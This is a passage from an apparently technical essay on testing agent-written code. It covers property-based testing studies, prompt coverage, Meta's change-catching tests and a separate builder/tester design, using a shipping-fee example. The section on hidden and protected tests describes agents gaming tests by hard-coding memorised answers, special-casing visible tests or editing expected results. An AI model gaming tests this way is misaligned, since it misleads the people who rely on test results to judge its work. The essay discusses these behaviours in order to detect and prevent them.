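How much this catches depends on the rule. The table shows four rules applied to two faulty versions of the shop's function. One version subtracts discounts but uses `>`, and the other uses `>=` but ignores discounts.

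| Rule | Version with `>` | Version that ignores discounts |
|---|---|---|
| The fee is either 0 or 5 | Passes | Passes |
| Adding goods to an order never raises the fee | Passes | Passes |
| Orders that cost the same after discounts have the same fee | Passes | Can fail |
| Orders of at least 50 after discounts ship free | Can fail | Passes |

The third rule exposes the missing discount without anyone working out a fee, but someone still has to know that discounts matter. The fourth rule catches the `>` only when an order is exactly $50. If a generator picked whole-dollar amounts uniformly at random from $0 to $200, 100 inputs would have about a 39% chance of including $50.

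Agents can now find such rules in a program's documentation and code. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) ran an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on 100 Python packages. It read the code, wrote and ran tests, and revised those it thought were mistaken, producing 984 bug reports. The researchers excluded the fifth of the reports that a model had ranked lowest and reviewed 50 of the rest. They judged 56% of those 50 valid and 32% worth sending to the maintainers. The agent found that a function in NumPy, a numerical library, sometimes returned negative numbers when sampling from a distribution that has no negative values. The maintainers merged a fix.

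At that rate, a valid bug cost about 10 dollars in model fees, not counting the reviewers' time. Some false alarms arose because the code's intended behavior was unclear. For example, a class in the requests library has "dict" in its name and builds on Python's dictionary type, so the agent tested whether it behaved like a dictionary. It didn't, but a maintainer had already explained that it wasn't meant to.

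In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) used the same agent design with Claude Opus 5 on ten large programs, including compilers and databases. They reported 180 bugs. Maintainers confirmed 109 (65 of them new), rejected 3, and had not yet responded to the rest. Only 24 of the 180 were crashes, hangs or uncaught errors. The others were wrong results, which a test can catch only if it has a good oracle.

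One of these bugs was in cronie, which runs jobs on a schedule. A job set for every second day of the week, starting on Sunday, should not run on Monday. The agent wrote a 92-line model of the rules in the manual and compared the model's schedule with cronie's, which also listed midnight on Monday.

The low rejection rate reflects a lot of screening. Before the 180 reports were filed, another agent discarded likely false alarms, and the researchers read and reproduced each remaining bug. In a separate sample of 30 failures from the agent's finished tests, only 9 were real bugs. *Ephyra* (2026) also had people working with agents, and lists 167 confirmed bugs in six open-source systems, 135 of them in the databases SQLite and Turso.

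The method found faults that established test suites had missed, but these studies don't separate human-written from model-written code. In most of Naziri and colleagues' tests, the rule came from the documentation, but a feature that an agent has just written may have no documentation except the agent's own.

Planted faults help estimate how many bugs the method misses. *PBT-Bench* (2026) has 100 problems from 40 Python libraries, using faults that a model proposed and the libraries' own tests did not catch. The best agent found 83% of the faults. But an agent could score well with rules that reject other correct code, as long as they accept the one correct version in the benchmark.

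In *SpecGuardBench*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents 291 written requirements from real projects, each with an existing implementation, and asked for checks and inputs to run them on. The checks had to reject a faulty version that the project's tests accepted, and accept several correct ones. No agent managed both on more than 63% of the tasks. The agents often caught the fault but also enforced details of the existing code that the requirement left open. When the implementation they saw was itself faulty, their success rates fell by 19 to 31 percentage points, even though they were told to follow the requirement and not the code.

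### Measuring how much of the request the tests cover

Code coverage cannot reveal a missing requirement, because there is no code for it. Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, propose measuring how much of the request the tests cover instead:

*prompt coverage = requirements covered by at least one test ÷ all requirements in the request*

Suppose the shop's request contains three requirements:

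- Charge 5 dollars for shipping.
- Waive the charge on orders of at least 50 dollars.
- Subtract discounts before applying the threshold.

Tests with orders of 10, 50 and 100 and no coupons should cover the first two of the three, for a prompt coverage of 67%. If the function ignores discounts, statement coverage, branch coverage and the mutation score are all 100% for these tests, so only prompt coverage shows that a test with a coupon is needed.

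Deciding which requirement a test covers is harder for a computer than recording which lines it ran. Tambon and colleagues use a language model's "surprise", which is high when the model gives a piece of text a low probability. They first measure how surprised the model is by a test, given the whole request. They then adjust the model's internal attention weights so that one requirement has more influence, and measure again. With *H* for surprise, *T* for the test and *R* for the requirement,

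*T covers R if H(T, with R emphasised) − H(T, with the whole request) < τ*

The threshold *τ* is zero or slightly below, to allow for noise. In practice, the researchers ask the model whether the test follows from the request and measure how unlikely the model is to answer "yes". This measurement requires access to the model's internals, so it does not work with models available only through a company's service.

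To see whether the measure helps, the researchers took 156 faulty programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder, each with a small set of tests that missed the fault. A model then added tests, guided either by lines of code that the existing tests didn't run or by requirements in the request that they didn't check.

| Problems | Faults detected, guided by code coverage | Faults detected, guided by prompt coverage |
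|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (88 faults) | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (68 faults) | 23.5% | 57.4% |

The improvement may come from what each model was shown rather than from the measure itself. The model guided by code coverage saw the faulty program, while the other model worked from the request. Konstantinou and colleagues found that models write much worse tests when they see faulty code. A third group that saw the request without the coverage marks would have shown how much the marks added.

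Wrong expected results also remained a problem. On HumanEval+, tests guided by prompt coverage triggered 92% of the faults but detected only about half. Hamidi and colleagues had similar trouble with oracles written from the task description.

A covered requirement may also have only a weak test. A test with 100 dollars of goods and a 10-dollar coupon might count as covering the third requirement because it involves a discount. But the order ships free whether or not the function subtracts the coupon. If nobody mentioned discounts in the request, the score would be 100% without any coupon test.

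### Tests for a single change

When an agent edits existing code, the old version can supply the expected results. A test that passes on the old code and fails on the new code shows a change in behaviour. Somebody then has to decide whether the change was intended.

Meta (2026) introduced such tests partly because agents were increasing the pace of code changes. A tool writes them when a developer submits a change, and nobody has to maintain them afterwards. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, describe the most successful version:

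1. A model infers the purpose of the change from its code, title and summary.
2. It lists ways in which an attempt to achieve that purpose could go wrong, and plants each of these faults in the old code.
3. It writes tests that pass on the old code and fail on the planted faults.
4. The tool runs the tests on the new code. Any failure is a possible bug.

Suppose the shop's function had subtracted discounts correctly until an agent reorganised it and dropped the subtraction. A test with 60 dollars of goods and a 15-dollar coupon would pass on the old code and fail on the new. Meta's engineers can start with a short message instead of reading the test. For the shop, it might be: "Shipping on this order used to cost 5 dollars and is now free. Is that expected?"

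This method found at least one difference in 7.9% of the changes it tested, compared with 1.6% to 3.6% for tests written without knowledge of the change. Most differences were harmless. False alarms typically came from badly built mocks or from tests that required data to be in a particular order. Rules and language models scored each failure, and discarding the lowest-scoring ones cut human review by about 70%.

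Reviewers then contacted engineers about 41 possible bugs. Eight (19.5%) were real, and four of those would have caused serious failures. The other 33 were false alarms, although the engineers needed at most a few minutes to dismiss each one. Spending that time is reasonable for Meta, which uses the tool on changes that another system has flagged as risky. It could take too much time for a project that runs the tool on every small edit.

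*Testora* (2025) describes a similar tool that compares behaviour before and after a pull request, then uses the request's description to judge whether a difference was intended. The tool found 19 real problems. Each request took about 12 minutes of computing and cost about a third of a cent. But an agent often writes both the code and the description, so the same misunderstanding could appear in both and make a harmful change look intended.

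Both tools look for regressions, so they suit agents that break something while working on something else. They offer much less protection for a new feature, which has no earlier behaviour to compare with. A fault that was already in the old code won't show up as a difference between the two versions. Meta could not measure how many bugs its tests missed, and the published results don't separate agents' changes from people's.

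### Hidden and protected tests

Hidden tests can catch code written to pass only the visible tests, such as code that looks up memorised fees in a table. *EvilGenie* held back a random 30% of its test cases, up to ten per problem, without telling the agents.

Hidden tests are most useful when they check something that the visible ones don't. In *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues used hidden tests that combined features the visible tests checked separately. They found that the gap between visible and hidden test scores was larger for bigger programs. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although size explained only part of the variation. Letting the agents keep working did not reliably close the gap, because they could raise the visible score by patching one feature at a time.

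Such a gap is not proof of gaming, as *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out, but the hidden tests expose the fault either way.

Someone has to write the hidden tests, and any that are wrong or too strict will reject good code that the agent had no chance to adapt. Hidden tests also become less effective with use, because each time a team tells the agent which one failed, the agent learns something about that test and can write code for that case alone. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding all the tests also made agents worse at tasks that could be solved honestly, so it makes more sense to hide only some of them.

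Protecting the visible tests from edits is simpler, and it creates no false alarms as long as the old tests are still right. When a requirement changes, a person has to approve the new expected results, but this small amount of extra work is worthwhile because it prevents the agent from changing them alone. Protection does not stop special-casing or strengthen weak tests.

### A separate tester

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) proposes dividing the work between a builder, which writes the program, and a tester, which never sees the builder's conversation or tests. The tester first writes tests from the specification alone. Once those tests are locked, the tester may read the program and add more. If a test fails, the builder receives the input and the wrong result, but not the test itself. A person makes the final decision about release.

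The researchers tried this on three small Python services, one for documents and payments, one for room bookings, and one for equipment loans. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the builder and, in a fresh conversation, the tester. To evaluate the tests, they planted 46 faults that a basic set of tests had missed. They ran the experiment five times per service, for 15 runs in all.

| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults detected | Correct programs blocked |
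|---|---|---|
| The builder | 85% | 0 of 15 |
| Separate tester, from the specification | 94% | 6 of 15 |
| Separate tester, from the specification and code together | 95% | 6 of 15 |
| Separate tester, specification first and code later | 96% | 8 of 15 |
| The same two steps with GPT-5.5 as tester | 87% | 0 of 15 |

The separate tester helped mainly with interactions that the builder had implemented correctly but never tested. In the payments service, for example, a retried payment must not go through twice, even if the user has logged out and back in. The builder's code handled this, but its tests would still have passed if a later change had broken it.

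The improvement is real but narrow. Most of the planted faults were equally easy for the builder and the separate tester to catch, and the separate tester did no better on the equipment service. The builder's own programs were correct in all 15 runs, so the tests had only planted faults to catch, and the experiment can't show how well they catch an agent's real mistakes.

Using another company's model did not improve detection. The comparison covered only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may have been the weaker tester. Still, starting a fresh conversation seems to have mattered more here than switching models.

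False alarms were the main drawback. Fewer than 2% of the Claude tester's tests were wrong, but a single wrong test can block a release. If 0.7% of tests are wrong, independently of one another, a suite of 100 has about a 50% chance of including at least one wrong test. Many of the wrong tests required behaviour that the specification left open, such as accepting passwords with characters that the computer cannot encode.

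The table shows the number of blocked programs after the researchers fixed a mistake in their test runner, which had been marking valid tests as failed when it could not run them. With those failures included, the two-step process blocked 14 of the 15 correct programs. In one run, the builder noticed the problem, explained it, and left its code unchanged. A person who saw only the word "blocked" could not have known that the code was correct.

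A separate tester can also help by asking about requirements that nobody wrote down. The researchers had deliberately left five points open in the specification for documents and payments. When the tester worked from the specification first, it raised some of them, such as whether upper and lower case should match in languages with accented letters, while the builder never raised any. A tester reading the shop's request could similarly ask whether the 50 dollars is before or after discounts. But no tester asked whether an administrator may read everyone's documents, which was the researchers' own example of an open question.
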